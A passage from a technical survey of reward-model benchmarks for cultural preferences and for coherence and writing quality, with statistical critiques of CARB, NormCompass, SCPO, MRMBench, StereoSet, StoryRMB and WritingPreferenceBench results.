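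Value questions are harder partly because people within a country disagree about them. Suppose 60% of a country's survey respondents give one answer and the reference text treats it as the national view. Because the label is fixed, a reward model could still learn it, but it would have to learn which answer has a narrow majority in each country. Customs, such as taking off one's shoes indoors, are easier because nearly everyone in the country knows them.

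### Comparing best-of-four accuracy with pairwise accuracy

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 90.1% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench and 72.6% on the same languages in CARB. M-RewardBench uses pairs of responses while CARB uses sets of four, so the 17.5-point gap may not be evidence of a cultural weakness.

To compare the two, split each CARB prompt into three pairs, with the chosen response in every pair. Let $k_i$ be the number of rejected responses on prompt $i$ that score at least as high as the chosen one. Best-of-four accuracy $B$ is the share of prompts with $k_i = 0$, and average pairwise accuracy is

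$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{3n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i$$

On every prompt that the model gets wrong, $k_i$ is 1, 2 or 3. If it is always 3, all three pairs are wrong on those prompts and $A = B$. If it is always 1, only one pair in three is wrong. Therefore

$$B \;\leq\; A \;\leq\; \frac{2 + B}{3}$$

For $B = 72.6\%$, the average pairwise accuracy can be from 72.6% to 90.9%. This range includes 90.1%, so we can't conclude from the two scores that the Skywork model is worse at cultural questions than at translated general ones.

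A pairwise accuracy of 90.1% on CARB would be close to the upper limit, however. It would require that on nearly every prompt the model got wrong, only one of the three rejected responses beat the chosen one. In a more typical case, if the scores of chosen and rejected responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, a best-of-four accuracy of 72.6% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 87%. Under that assumption, the format accounts for all but about three points of the gap.

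Comparing models on the same test gives better evidence that the two benchmarks measure different abilities. Two generative reward models, RRM-7B and DeepSeek-GRM-27B, both scored 79.9% on M-RewardBench, but they scored 40.9% and 59.9% on CARB. GPT-4o scored 80.3% on M-RewardBench and 72.3% on CARB. The format may still matter, because a model trained to compare two responses may do badly when it has to compare four at once.

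### Which features change the scores

To test whether reward models respond to cultural content, the researchers took 100 commonsense items each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and altered the responses in four ways. One alteration replaced the central custom or concept with a different one, which should change the score. The other three removed the name of the culture, translated the response into another language, or rephrased it. The researchers consider these superficial and expect them to have little effect on the score.

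Five classifiers and five generative models were tested. For the best classifier and the two best generative models, changing the concept had the largest effect. For the other seven, the superficial changes had more effect than the change of content. A model can therefore pick many of the chosen responses correctly while relying mainly on language or cultural labels. Counterfactual pairs expose the same kind of shortcut for length and jargon.

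One of the three superficial changes, translating the response into another language, may not be superficial. Someone who asks a question in Arabic and gets an answer in Chinese has good reason to be dissatisfied, so a reward model isn't necessarily wrong to lower the translated response's score. For the generative models, the researchers also measured the probability of generating each response rather than the verdict that determines CARB accuracy.

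In another test, the researchers kept the prompt in its original language and translated each response into ten languages. They measured consistency as $e^{-k|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in score between a translation and the response in the prompt's language, and $k$ is a constant. Stronger models were generally more consistent, while two of the weaker classifiers favoured responses in English. Unlike preference accuracy, this measure changes with the scale of the scores, so a model can look more consistent simply because its scores are smaller.

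### CARB scores and the behaviour of policies

The researchers tested whether a reward model's CARB score predicts how well it performs in best-of-16 selection. Four policies each generated 16 responses to every prompt in three tests of cultural knowledge, and each of 20 reward models picked one response per prompt. The researchers ranked the reward models by the quality of their picks and compared this ranking with those from CARB and M-RewardBench. The rank correlation averaged 0.66 for CARB and 0.27 for M-RewardBench across the 12 combinations of policy and test.

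The published average correlation for M-RewardBench is probably too low. The paper's appendix ranks the reward models by the quality of their picks twice, once for comparison with each benchmark. The two rankings should be identical, but they differ. For one policy and test, a small Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier is 7th in one and 20th in the other. Using the ranking given with CARB for both benchmarks raises the average correlation for M-RewardBench to about 0.49. The appendix also ranks INF-ORM-70B 16th of 20 on M-RewardBench, although the paper elsewhere reports a score of 90.4% for it, slightly above that of the model the appendix ranks first. CARB still predicts the results better, but its lead is much smaller than the published correlations suggest.

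Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The researchers trained one policy with each of 17 reward models, using 5,000 prompts each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. GPT-4o then rated the trained policies' answers on two of the cultural tests, BLEnD and OMGEval. The researchers report that CARB explains more than 60% of the variation in these ratings ($r^2 > 0.6$), while M-RewardBench explains less than 10%. They wrote "CARE" instead of CARB here, which is the name of a separate dataset of cultural preferences that they used for training. This must be a misprint, because the CARB scores in the appendix give $r^2$ values of about 0.68 for BLEnD and 0.65 for OMGEval.

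One unusual entry lowers $r^2$ for M-RewardBench. The reward model's accuracy is 31.04%, far below chance, although the policy trained with it did well. The entry is labelled ArmoRM, but another row with the same label lists an accuracy of 59.86%, so the name or the score may be wrong. Without this entry, $r^2$ for M-RewardBench rises to about 0.35 on BLEnD and 0.23 on OMGEval, still well below CARB's figures.

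### Training a reward model to state cultural criteria

The CARB paper also introduces Think-as-Locals, a way to train generative reward models. The model first writes criteria for a good answer in the culture concerned, then judges which of two responses is better. During reinforcement learning, it gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It also gets a reward for criteria that make the correct verdict more probable than it would be without them.

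| Generative reward model | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 (7B), original version | 77.8% | 54.6% |
| RM-R1 (7B), retrained on the researchers' data | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Think-as-Locals (7B) | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no further training | 86.0% | 71.4% |
| Think-as-Locals (32B) | 89.5% | 84.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 16.2 points on CARB, but most of the gain seems to come from the training data. RM-R1, an existing method that also trains a model to reason before it gives a verdict, reached 75.5% with the same data, so the new reward design seems to account for only about three points of the gain.

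The retrained RM-R1 gained 20.9 points on CARB but only 1.4 on M-RewardBench. Cultural training data can therefore greatly improve accuracy on CARB while barely changing it on a test of translated prompts. Some of the gain may be specific to CARB, since the training data included the researchers' own preference pairs, which may resemble CARB's questions.

In a repeat of the alteration test, the trained model responded more to the change of custom and less to the superficial changes than the original model did. Writing out the criteria strengthened this effect.

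### Proper conduct in a situation

A reward model may apply a custom correctly when a question names it but miss it when a story only hints at it. To test for this, Yuan and colleagues took 1,629 written norms and had GPT-5.5 place each one in up to three social situations without stating it. The reader has to infer the custom and decide what the character should do.

One copy of GPT-5.5 then answered each scenario's question without seeing the norm. Another compared the answer with the norm and checked whether the scenario lacked clues or gave the norm away. If there was a problem, other copies revised the scenario or advised on a better answer, for up to five rounds. The final dataset has 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures, and 222 of them form a test called NormCompass. Because a scenario stayed in the dataset only if GPT-5.5 eventually inferred the norm and acted on it, the test excludes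 situations that this model consistently misunderstood.

To train reward models, the researchers collected answers from many language models. GPT-5.6 Sol was given the norm and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well the proposed action suited the situation. Two answers to the same question could form a preference pair if their ratings differed. The researchers used these pairs to train two classifier reward models, CRISP-RM-0.6B and CRISP-RM-4B, with the Bradley-Terry loss.

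They compared these with seven general reward models in best-of-16 selection, using responses from six language models. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated the selected answers on NormCompass. On CultureForest, an existing test of conduct in social situations, a separate verifier checked each answer against three norms. The table includes three of the seven general models:

| Selection by | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest |
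|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| CRISP-RM-4B | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| CRISP-RM-0.6B | 3.87 | 58.89 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 3.83 | 55.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 3.79 | 56.01 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.69 | 55.63 |

On NormCompass, INF-ORM-70B came within 0.09 points of the specialised model. On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than random choice, and did worse with 16 candidates than with 8. These models must partly reward some quality that is more common in responses that break the norms.

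A test with controlled responses suggests that this quality could be politeness. For 71 scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an appropriate answer, a generic one that left out the decisive action, and an opposite one that politely broke the norm. The general reward models often preferred the appropriate answer to the generic one but were much less reliable at choosing between the appropriate answer and the opposite one. In a scenario about a farewell at a German workplace, the appropriate answer was to open the gift in front of the group. The general reward models preferred the opposite answer, which thanked everyone warmly and left the gift for later. Without the norm, many people would probably find that answer just as considerate.

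Yuan and colleagues then trained three policies, using either CRISP-RM-4B or a Skywork classifier of the same size. They added a third test, CulShield, which consists of yes-or-no questions about cultural knowledge. The table shows the change from each policy's starting score:

| Policy | Reward model | NormCompass | CultureForest | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Skywork | +0.24 | −32.22 | +3.59 |
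| Qwen3-4B | CRISP-RM | +0.42 | +1.42 | +7.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | Skywork | −0.11 | −30.68 | +2.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | CRISP-RM | +0.24 | +0.01 | +4.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork | +0.48 | −8.01 | +5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | CRISP-RM | +0.73 | +11.86 | +4.65 |

The specialised reward model did better than Skywork in eight of the nine comparisons. Both scenario tests give badly formatted output a score of zero, which affects some of the results. When only correctly formatted answers are counted, the DeepSeek policy's gain on CultureForest with CRISP-RM falls from 11.86 to 9.15 points, but the two Qwen policies still show large losses with Skywork.

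Training Qwen3-4B on the Skywork classifier's scores lowered the model's CultureForest score by 32 points, and the reason is unclear. When the classifier was used for best-of-16 selection, the responses it chose scored only 1.6 points below random choice. The same training improved the model's results on NormCompass and CulShield, so a general decline in cultural knowledge can't explain the drop.

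The researchers tried adding a second reward for recognising the relevant norm. A separate model took the policy's answer, its explanation and the true norm as input, and estimated the probability that the explanation was based on that norm. This reward raised the NormCompass scores of all three policies by a further 0.06 to 0.17 points. On CulShield, it raised Qwen3-8B's score slightly but lowered the scores of the other two policies by two to three points.

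### Whose judgement the labels record

CARB labels a response correct if it fits the reference text, and NormCompass labels it good if it follows the written norm. Neither uses votes by members of a culture. This makes the labels consistent, but any error or simplification in the source carries over into them. A single national norm also hides opposite preferences within a country.

Human checks of the labels don't fully solve this problem. For CARB, three annotators checked a sample of 200 items from each culture, judging whether the chosen responses were appropriate and the rejected ones incorrect. The annotators were students who first read the source material to learn about the culture and had machine translations to help them. Their judgements therefore show mainly that the labels fit the source, and someone who grew up in the culture might disagree with both the source and the labels.

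The level of agreement is also uncertain. CARB reports agreement above 80% in its main text, but its appendix gives 72.5% for the chosen responses and 81.1% for the rejected ones. When GPT-4 checked the full benchmark, the figures were 65.1% and 84.8%. The lower agreement on chosen responses suggests that recognising a wrong custom is easier, for both people and models, than confirming that an answer is right.

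For NormCompass, two annotators rated 100 responses with the norm in front of them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.700, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement between the annotators and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.732. The language model therefore applied a given norm about as consistently as a person did, but this check doesn't test whether people in the relevant country accept the norm.

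This problem gets worse when a language model both produces the labels and judges the results. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers CRISP-RM learned from, then rated the answers CRISP-RM selected. If GPT-5.6 Sol misjudges how a norm applies, CRISP-RM can learn the same error and get a higher NormCompass score for it. The results on the other two tests are more convincing because GPT-5.6 Sol didn't score them. CulShield, one of the two, has fixed answers and needs no judge. CRISP-RM's advantage over Skywork was smaller there, and Skywork did better for the DeepSeek policy.

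CARB has some of the same overlap. GPT-4o wrote and translated prompts, supplied some of the chosen responses and rated the trained policies. Qwen3-235B, the top-ranked reward model, was one of the 24 models that wrote responses. GPT-4o ranked below several other generative models, so there is no clear sign that it gained from its role. Its ratings of the policies' answers also correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators, which is better support for their accuracy than agreement with another language model would be.

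### Learning from the choices of people in each country

PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people in many countries, records those people's own preferences. Participants scored the responses they received, often on controversial subjects, and researchers can turn those scores into preference pairs. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used these pairs to train separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

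Their method, SCPO, starts from a general reward model and tries to teach it what is distinctive about a country without losing what it already knows. Let $m$ be the general model's margin on a pair. A filter keeps only pairs with $\sigma(m) < \tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$, these are the pairs on which the model and the person disagree. Each remaining pair then receives the weight

$$W = \min\big(e^{m/\beta},\, 1\big)$$

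where $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With $\beta = 1$, a margin of −0.5 gives a weight of 0.61 and a margin of −3 gives 0.05. The researchers reason that a small disagreement is more likely to reflect a subtle cultural difference, while a large one may be an annotation error or an extreme view. But the method can't tell an error from a deeply held local preference, and it reduces the influence of both.

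The researchers tested SCPO with a small reward model from OpenAssistant and a larger one called Tülu 3. The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries. The middle column covers only the pairs that the general OpenAssistant model ranked wrongly, so this model scores 0% there by definition.

| Training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, pairs it first got wrong | Tülu 3, all pairs |
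|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.55% | 0% | 62.55% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.12% | 27.37% | 62.86% |
| Filter only | 46.87% | 63.01% | 39.11% |
| Weights only | 61.13% | 18.21% | 63.01% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.42% | 28.69% | 61.79% |

Training only on disagreements was harmful. The OpenAssistant model learned to rank 63% of its earlier errors correctly, but its overall accuracy fell below chance. It must therefore have got only about 35% of its previously correct pairs right. It had evidently learned to reverse many of its old preferences, including ones that people in the country shared.

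The full method avoided this and beat ordinary training by 1.3 points on the OpenAssistant model. Which pairs are dropped seems to matter, because a filter that dropped the same number at random did about 3.5 points worse. But with Tülu 3, the full method did slightly worse than no training, and the best version improved on ordinary training by only 0.15 points.

Results for individual countries are much less certain. In Mexico, accuracy with the OpenAssistant model rose from 51.6% to 60.9% with ordinary training and to 67.7% with an untuned version of SCPO. But most of the percentages reported for Mexico are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, which would give each score a standard error of more than four points. The researchers set aside only 15% of each country's participants for testing and included any country with more than 20 participants, so a country's score could depend on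 the choices of three or four people. All the conversations were in English, although most people in Chile and Mexico speak Spanish. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide the views of minorities and that the models may not reflect preferences that people express in their own language.

They also compared their reward models with a much larger set of opinions, the national survey results in GlobalOpinionQA. The reward model scored each possible answer to a survey question, and the researchers measured how closely the scores matched the share of people who chose each answer. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average rose from 83.0 for the general model to 89.7 with SCPO. Chile, Mexico and Canada each gained about nine points, while Australia fell slightly. The average probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers included only countries where SCPO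 had already beaten ordinary training on PRISM.

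## Accuracy on coherence and writing quality

Researchers use "coherence" for all three qualities in the table below, and reward models are much more accurate on some of them than on others. The qualities don't always occur together. For example, an answer can be easy to read but irrelevant to the question, and a story can be clear in every sentence but have an ending that contradicts its beginning.

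| Meaning of coherence | Example of a failure | Typical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The response is clear and consistent in itself | an explanation that contradicts its first sentence | two answers to one question, one slightly easier to follow |
| The response follows from its context | a remark about the weather after a question about tax | a relevant sentence and an irrelevant one |
| A long text holds together | a mystery whose solution ignores the clues | two complete stories or essays |

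### Why clear responses yield few useful pairs

*HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of rated chatbot responses, defines coherence as how "lucid, cogent, and self-consistent" a response is. The scale runs from 0 (incomprehensible) to 4 (perfectly clear). A response with one or two confusing places gets a 3.

For the successor dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, most of them from Nvidia's own language models. At least three people rated each response. The newer responses came from stronger models, and their coherence ratings moved towards the top of the scale:

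| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average coherence rating (0–4) | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Standard deviation | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Correlation of coherence with helpfulness | 0.63 | 0.50 |

These figures narrowly limit how many HelpSteer2 responses can have the top rating. Let $d$ be 4 minus a response's rating, and suppose that ratings are whole numbers. The average of $d$ is then 0.361, and the average of $d(d-1)$ is 0.191. For any $d$ from 1 to 4,

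$$\frac{d(d-1)}{4} \;\leq\; d - 1 \;\leq\; \frac{d(d-1)}{2}$$

The share of responses below the top rating equals the average of $d$ minus the average of $d-1$, counting $d-1$ as zero for top-rated responses. That share is between 26.5% and 31.3%, so roughly 70% of responses received the top rating of 4.

If the two responses to a prompt had independent ratings, both would get a 4 in about half of the pairs. Neither response in such a pair is more coherent, so a benchmark maker has to drop the pair or label it based on some other quality. In many of the remaining pairs, the ratings probably differ by one point.

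*Probing Preference Representations* gives an example of a small difference deciding a coherence label. Two answers explain which molecule makes a cell release calcium. Both name the same molecule, describe the same steps and end with a summary. The human judge rated the first more coherent because it read more smoothly. A reward model that scored the second higher would get the pair wrong, but few users would notice the mistake.

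Raters also agree less about coherence than about helpfulness. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between two raters}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.43 on coherence and 0.79 on helpfulness in the final data. Kappa can be low because raters disagree widely or because ratings hardly vary, which makes the disagreement expected by chance small too. Helpfulness ratings had a standard deviation of 1.27, about twice that of coherence. A rough calculation from the two standard deviations suggests that raters were no further apart, in points, on coherence than on helpfulness. They mostly agreed that the responses were clear but disagreed about which ones deserved a 3.

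Agreement on coherence had started at only 0.17 but rose after the researchers improved the process, partly by clarifying the instructions. One clarification dealt with whether raters should consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging coherence. Some of the early disagreement may therefore have come from raters defining coherence differently.

The narrow range of coherence also affects reward models that learn from overall preferences. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness but only 0.50 with coherence. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly every response is coherent, factual accuracy matters more to how helpful a response seems. Such data gives a reward model few examples in which poor coherence decides the preference. The responses date from 2024 or earlier, and the problem is probably worse with responses from today's models, at least on ordinary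 questions.

### What MRMBench shows about coherence

*Probing Preference Representations* tests reward models without using pairs. Its benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether a reward model's internal representation of a response contains information about six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The ratings for all but harmlessness come from the original HelpSteer.

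The test uses a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the same representation $h$ that the reward model's final layer turns into a score. The researchers keep the reward model fixed and train only the probe. For coherence, they train it on 9,829 rated responses, then measure how often it predicts the right class for 1,038 others.

In the easy version, a response counts as coherent if its rating is 4 and incoherent if it is lower. About two thirds of the "incoherent" training examples have a rating of 3, so most of them are fairly clear. The hard version has three classes: ratings of 0 to 2, ratings of 3, and ratings of 4. These are the coherence results for five reward models:

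| Reward model | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.5% |
| Skywork-8B | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 72.6% | 21.4% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 71.6% | 20.6% |

The researchers report that scores on coherence and harmlessness do not fall significantly on the hard version. They say this is because many reward models already capture even subtle differences in these qualities.

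A simpler explanation is that the probes mostly predict the largest class. Responses with a rating of 4 make up 68% of the coherence training data, and they form one class in both versions. A probe that always predicted "coherent" would therefore get the same score on each. The paper gives class sizes only for the training data, but the results suggest that this score is about 72.6% on the test data. Seven models are within 0.1 points of that figure on the easy version and five on the hard one. The only score listed above 72.7% is 90.9% for UltraRM-13B, whose easy-version scores seem to have shifted by one column.

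The other qualities fit this explanation. Accuracy clearly falls on correctness, complexity and verbosity, where the hard version splits the largest class in two. It mostly stays about the same on helpfulness, where the largest class isn't split, although the researchers don't mention helpfulness as an exception. Skywork-8B, for example, falls from 72.7% to 50.0% on correctness but only from 70.8% to 69.9% on helpfulness.

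The scores are also unreliable for some models. Of the 35 models tested, which include some plain language models for comparison, 10 score between 17% and 22% on the hard version of coherence, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. About 21% of the training examples are rated 3, so the probes for these models may be predicting 3 almost every time. The same 10 models also do badly on correctness and complexity, which suggests that their probes failed to train properly.

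Even a very accurate probe would not guarantee high preference accuracy. A classifier reward model can use information about coherence only if its representation contains it, but the final layer may still give it no weight. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for coherence and one for length, and the final layer gives all its weight to length. A probe could classify coherence perfectly from the first number, but the reward model would always score the longer response higher.

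A reward model can also rank pairs correctly when its scores classify single responses poorly, because preference accuracy only compares responses to the same prompt, while the probe has to apply one standard to every prompt. Suppose the coherent and incoherent answers to an easy question score 9 and 8, and those to a hard question score 3 and 2. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no single cut-off separates the coherent answers from the incoherent ones, and the best cut-off classifies three of the four correctly.

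The paper also proposes a way to tell which qualities a particular score relies on. It finds typical representations for each quality and measures how far a new response's representation is from them:

$$d(h, c) = \lVert h - c \rVert$$

Here $c$ is the centre of a group of similar representations. The researchers interpret a small distance as a sign that the score relies more on that quality. But the distance doesn't depend on the final layer's weights, so it can't show whether those weights use the information.

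MRMBench therefore gives little evidence about how well reward models judge coherence. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would show whether the probes can identify the less coherent responses.

### Relevant and irrelevant sentences

Preference pairs are more informative when one response plainly doesn't fit its context. StereoSet, a dataset for measuring social bias, contains such pairs. Each item has a short context and three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is irrelevant. For instance, an irrelevant continuation of a sentence introducing a nurse might describe a frozen lake.

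Ghazaryan and Dönmez used 2,123 items on race, profession, gender and religion. They compared the stereotypical continuation with each of the other two and reported the results as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the non-stereotypical sentence scores higher. Converted into percentages, the results are:

| Reward model | Scores the stereotypical sentence above the irrelevant one | Scores the anti-stereotypical sentence above the stereotypical one |
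|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 94.7% | 44.7% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 91.0% | 47.5% |
| Skywork-8B | 87.0% | 49.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| InternLM2-7B | 44.2% | 59.2% |

Four of the five models usually prefer the sentence that follows from the context, even though it is stereotypical. Length doesn't explain this preference. The irrelevant sentences are shorter on average, but when the researchers kept only those that matched the relevant sentence in length, these four models preferred the relevant sentence slightly more often, in 88 to 96% of pairs.

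Whether 94.7% is a good result depends on the purpose of the test. The researchers built the pairs to study bias, so their data format marks the irrelevant sentence as chosen. With that label, Eurus has a preference accuracy of about 5%. For a test of coherence, the label should be reversed, and the same scores give an accuracy of about 95%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez avoid the problem by reporting the direction of the preference instead of accuracy.

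The stereotypes also make this an imperfect test of coherence, because a reward model may score the relevant sentence lower for being stereotypical. Comparing the irrelevant sentence with the anti-stereotypical one avoids this problem. The researchers report this comparison for InternLM2-7B, using sentences of similar length. The model still scored the irrelevant sentence higher in about 52% of pairs, so avoiding stereotypes can't fully explain its preference for irrelevant text.

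Avoiding stereotypes seems to be part of the explanation. InternLM2-7B preferred the irrelevant sentence most often on race (64%) and religion (68%), where it also avoided stereotypes most strongly. Across 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more tended to prefer the relevant sentence less strongly (rank correlation 0.63).

As in the commonsense test, changing the prompt template reversed InternLM2-7B's results. With an explicit instruction to continue the text, the model scored the relevant sentence higher in 87% of pairs, up from 44%. Its preference for anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 59% to 45%, close to the other four models' rates.

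Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn that a model like InternLM2-7B could rank relevant responses too low in best-of-N selection. They did not test this, and the effect of the instruction suggests that the risk depends on the prompt. Users usually say what they want, so the original template, which had no explicit instruction, may exaggerate the problem.

### Choosing the most coherent story

A reward model must compare events that may be hundreds of words apart to judge whether a story is coherent. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 story prompts, each with one chosen and three rejected stories. Language models wrote most of the stories, and people wrote some of those for about 250 prompts.

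Four other language models scored the stories overall and on coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance. If their overall rankings broadly agreed, a majority vote decided the order and people checked it. If the rankings differed too much, people ranked the stories themselves.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by the quality that best separated the chosen story from the others. For each quality they calculated

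$$\text{gap} = \text{chosen story's score} - \text{average score of the three rejected stories}$$

and normally assigned the prompt to the quality with the largest gap, using further rules for close cases. This put 265 prompts under coherence. The chosen stories in this group may also be better in other ways, so the group is not a pure test of coherence.

These are best-of-four results, for which guessing gives 25%:

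| Model | Coherence prompts | Average of the five groups, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 36.6% | 32.7% |
| Skywork-8B | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| InternLM2-7B | 18.5% | 18.7% |

The coherence scores are close to the averages, so coherence is not unusually hard for these models. Most of the general classifiers do badly on stories of every kind. ArmoRM is an exception, choosing correctly about twice as often as expected from guessing.

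InternLM2-7B's accuracy of 18.5% is unlikely to be just bad luck. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tend to favour stories by language models over stories by people. A reward model with that tendency would do worse than chance on prompts where the chosen story is by a person.

StoryReward-Qwen is Qwen3-8B trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. For some pairs, a language model rewrote part of a person's story, for example by changing only the ending so that it no longer fitted the plot. This training raised accuracy on the coherence prompts from 55.8% to 77.5%, so the general classifiers are well below the accuracy ceiling. But language models labelled part of the training data and most of the test, so StoryReward-Qwen may partly have learned which stories language models rate highly.

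### Creative writing without obvious errors

WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, tests the harder task of judging which of two texts is better written after responses with clear faults have been removed. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs from 51 categories, including poems, speeches, product reviews and fan fiction.

Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full requests, and the instructors revised them. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request.

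Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative work of publishable quality, and a 2 meant well-structured but predictable work. Two responses became a test pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, their scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not too different.

The annotators' guidelines covered coherence, including whether the structure was complete, the ideas were consistent and a story developed clearly. But annotators gave each response a single overall score. In English, the median score was 3 for chosen responses and 2 for rejected ones, so a typical rejected text was well structured. A reward model that judged structure perfectly could still rank such a pair wrongly if it missed the difference in originality.

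| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

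The classifiers average 52.7%, which the researchers call statistically indistinguishable from chance. But RM-Mistral's accuracy of 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs is more than eight standard errors above 50%. AceMath's poor results on creative writing are not surprising, because it is a reward model for mathematics.

The published results also seem to contain a mistake. AceMath and Skywork-Reward-Gemma have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, which suggests that someone copied figures from one row into the other. Leaving out both models' English results raises the classifiers' average to 54.7%, which is still low.

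The paper's summary gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models that reason before judging, but this is one model's result in English. The three generative models average 64.6% across the two languages. The researchers conclude that judging creative writing may require explicit reasoning, though some of their results are evidence against this. Two of the generative models are the same size and both write out their reasoning, yet their accuracy in English differs by 25 points.

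Fourteen language models acting as judges averaged only 53.9%, although several reasoned before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7% and 62.7%. These models date from 2025, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

Disagreement among the annotators can't explain most of the classifiers' errors in English. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B reached 81.8% there, which no model could expect to do if the labels were mostly noise, so the accuracy ceiling must be around 80% or higher.

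The pairs may not isolate taste as well as the researchers intended. Chosen English responses average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at about 962 and 792. A reward model could therefore raise its accuracy on these pairs by favouring longer responses. Rejected Chinese responses have an average score of only 1.1, and a 1 under the guidelines means a text with significant problems, such as a rigid template or awkward word choice. Some of them probably had faults that most readers would notice.

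### Differences between genres

Accuracy varies widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Reward-Gemma scored 81.8%. The researchers call such swings catastrophic failures and conclude that the models rely on rules of thumb that work only in particular genres.

Chance could plausibly explain the results for the smallest genres. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs, although the paper reports at least 20 per category in each language. If there were 11, AceMath got two right and Skywork nine. Random guessing would produce a score at least that far from half, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time. The paper reports results for 21 models in several small genres, so chance alone could produce some scores like these.

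The differences in English fiction are more convincing, because fiction covers 15 of the 51 categories and so should have far more pairs than poetry. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.6% and RM-Mistral 62.9%, while the duplicated figure is 33.9%. Whichever classifier that figure belongs to, it scored the less-liked story higher about two times in three. It may have given higher scores to the conventional structure that annotators found competent but predictable.

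### One reward model on four tests of coherence and writing

Skywork-8B took part in all four tests, although *Beyond Correctness* doesn't specify which version of the model it used.

| Test | What the model had to distinguish | Result | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | a relevant sentence from an irrelevant one | 87.0% | 50% |
| MRMBench, easy version (probe accuracy) | perfectly clear responses from the rest | 70.1% | about 72.6%, always answering "coherent" |
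| StoryRMB, coherence prompts (best of four) | the best of four stories | 29.4% | 25% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | original writing from competent writing | 53.1% | 50% |

If the scores of the chosen and rejected stories follow normal distributions with the same spread, 29.4% on best-of-four corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 55%, close to the result on creative writing. Skywork-8B's preference accuracy is high when one sentence is irrelevant and near chance when every candidate is readable. A low score on comparisons between readable candidates is not evidence that a reward model can't recognise an incoherent response.

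The tests also differ in length, subject and the source of their labels, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from coherence itself. A more direct test would check whether the reward model scores a long text higher than a copy in which only the structure has been damaged. The altered endings that Xia and colleagues used as training data could be used for this if people confirmed that each change made the story less coherent.

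## What the test data cover and what can be concluded

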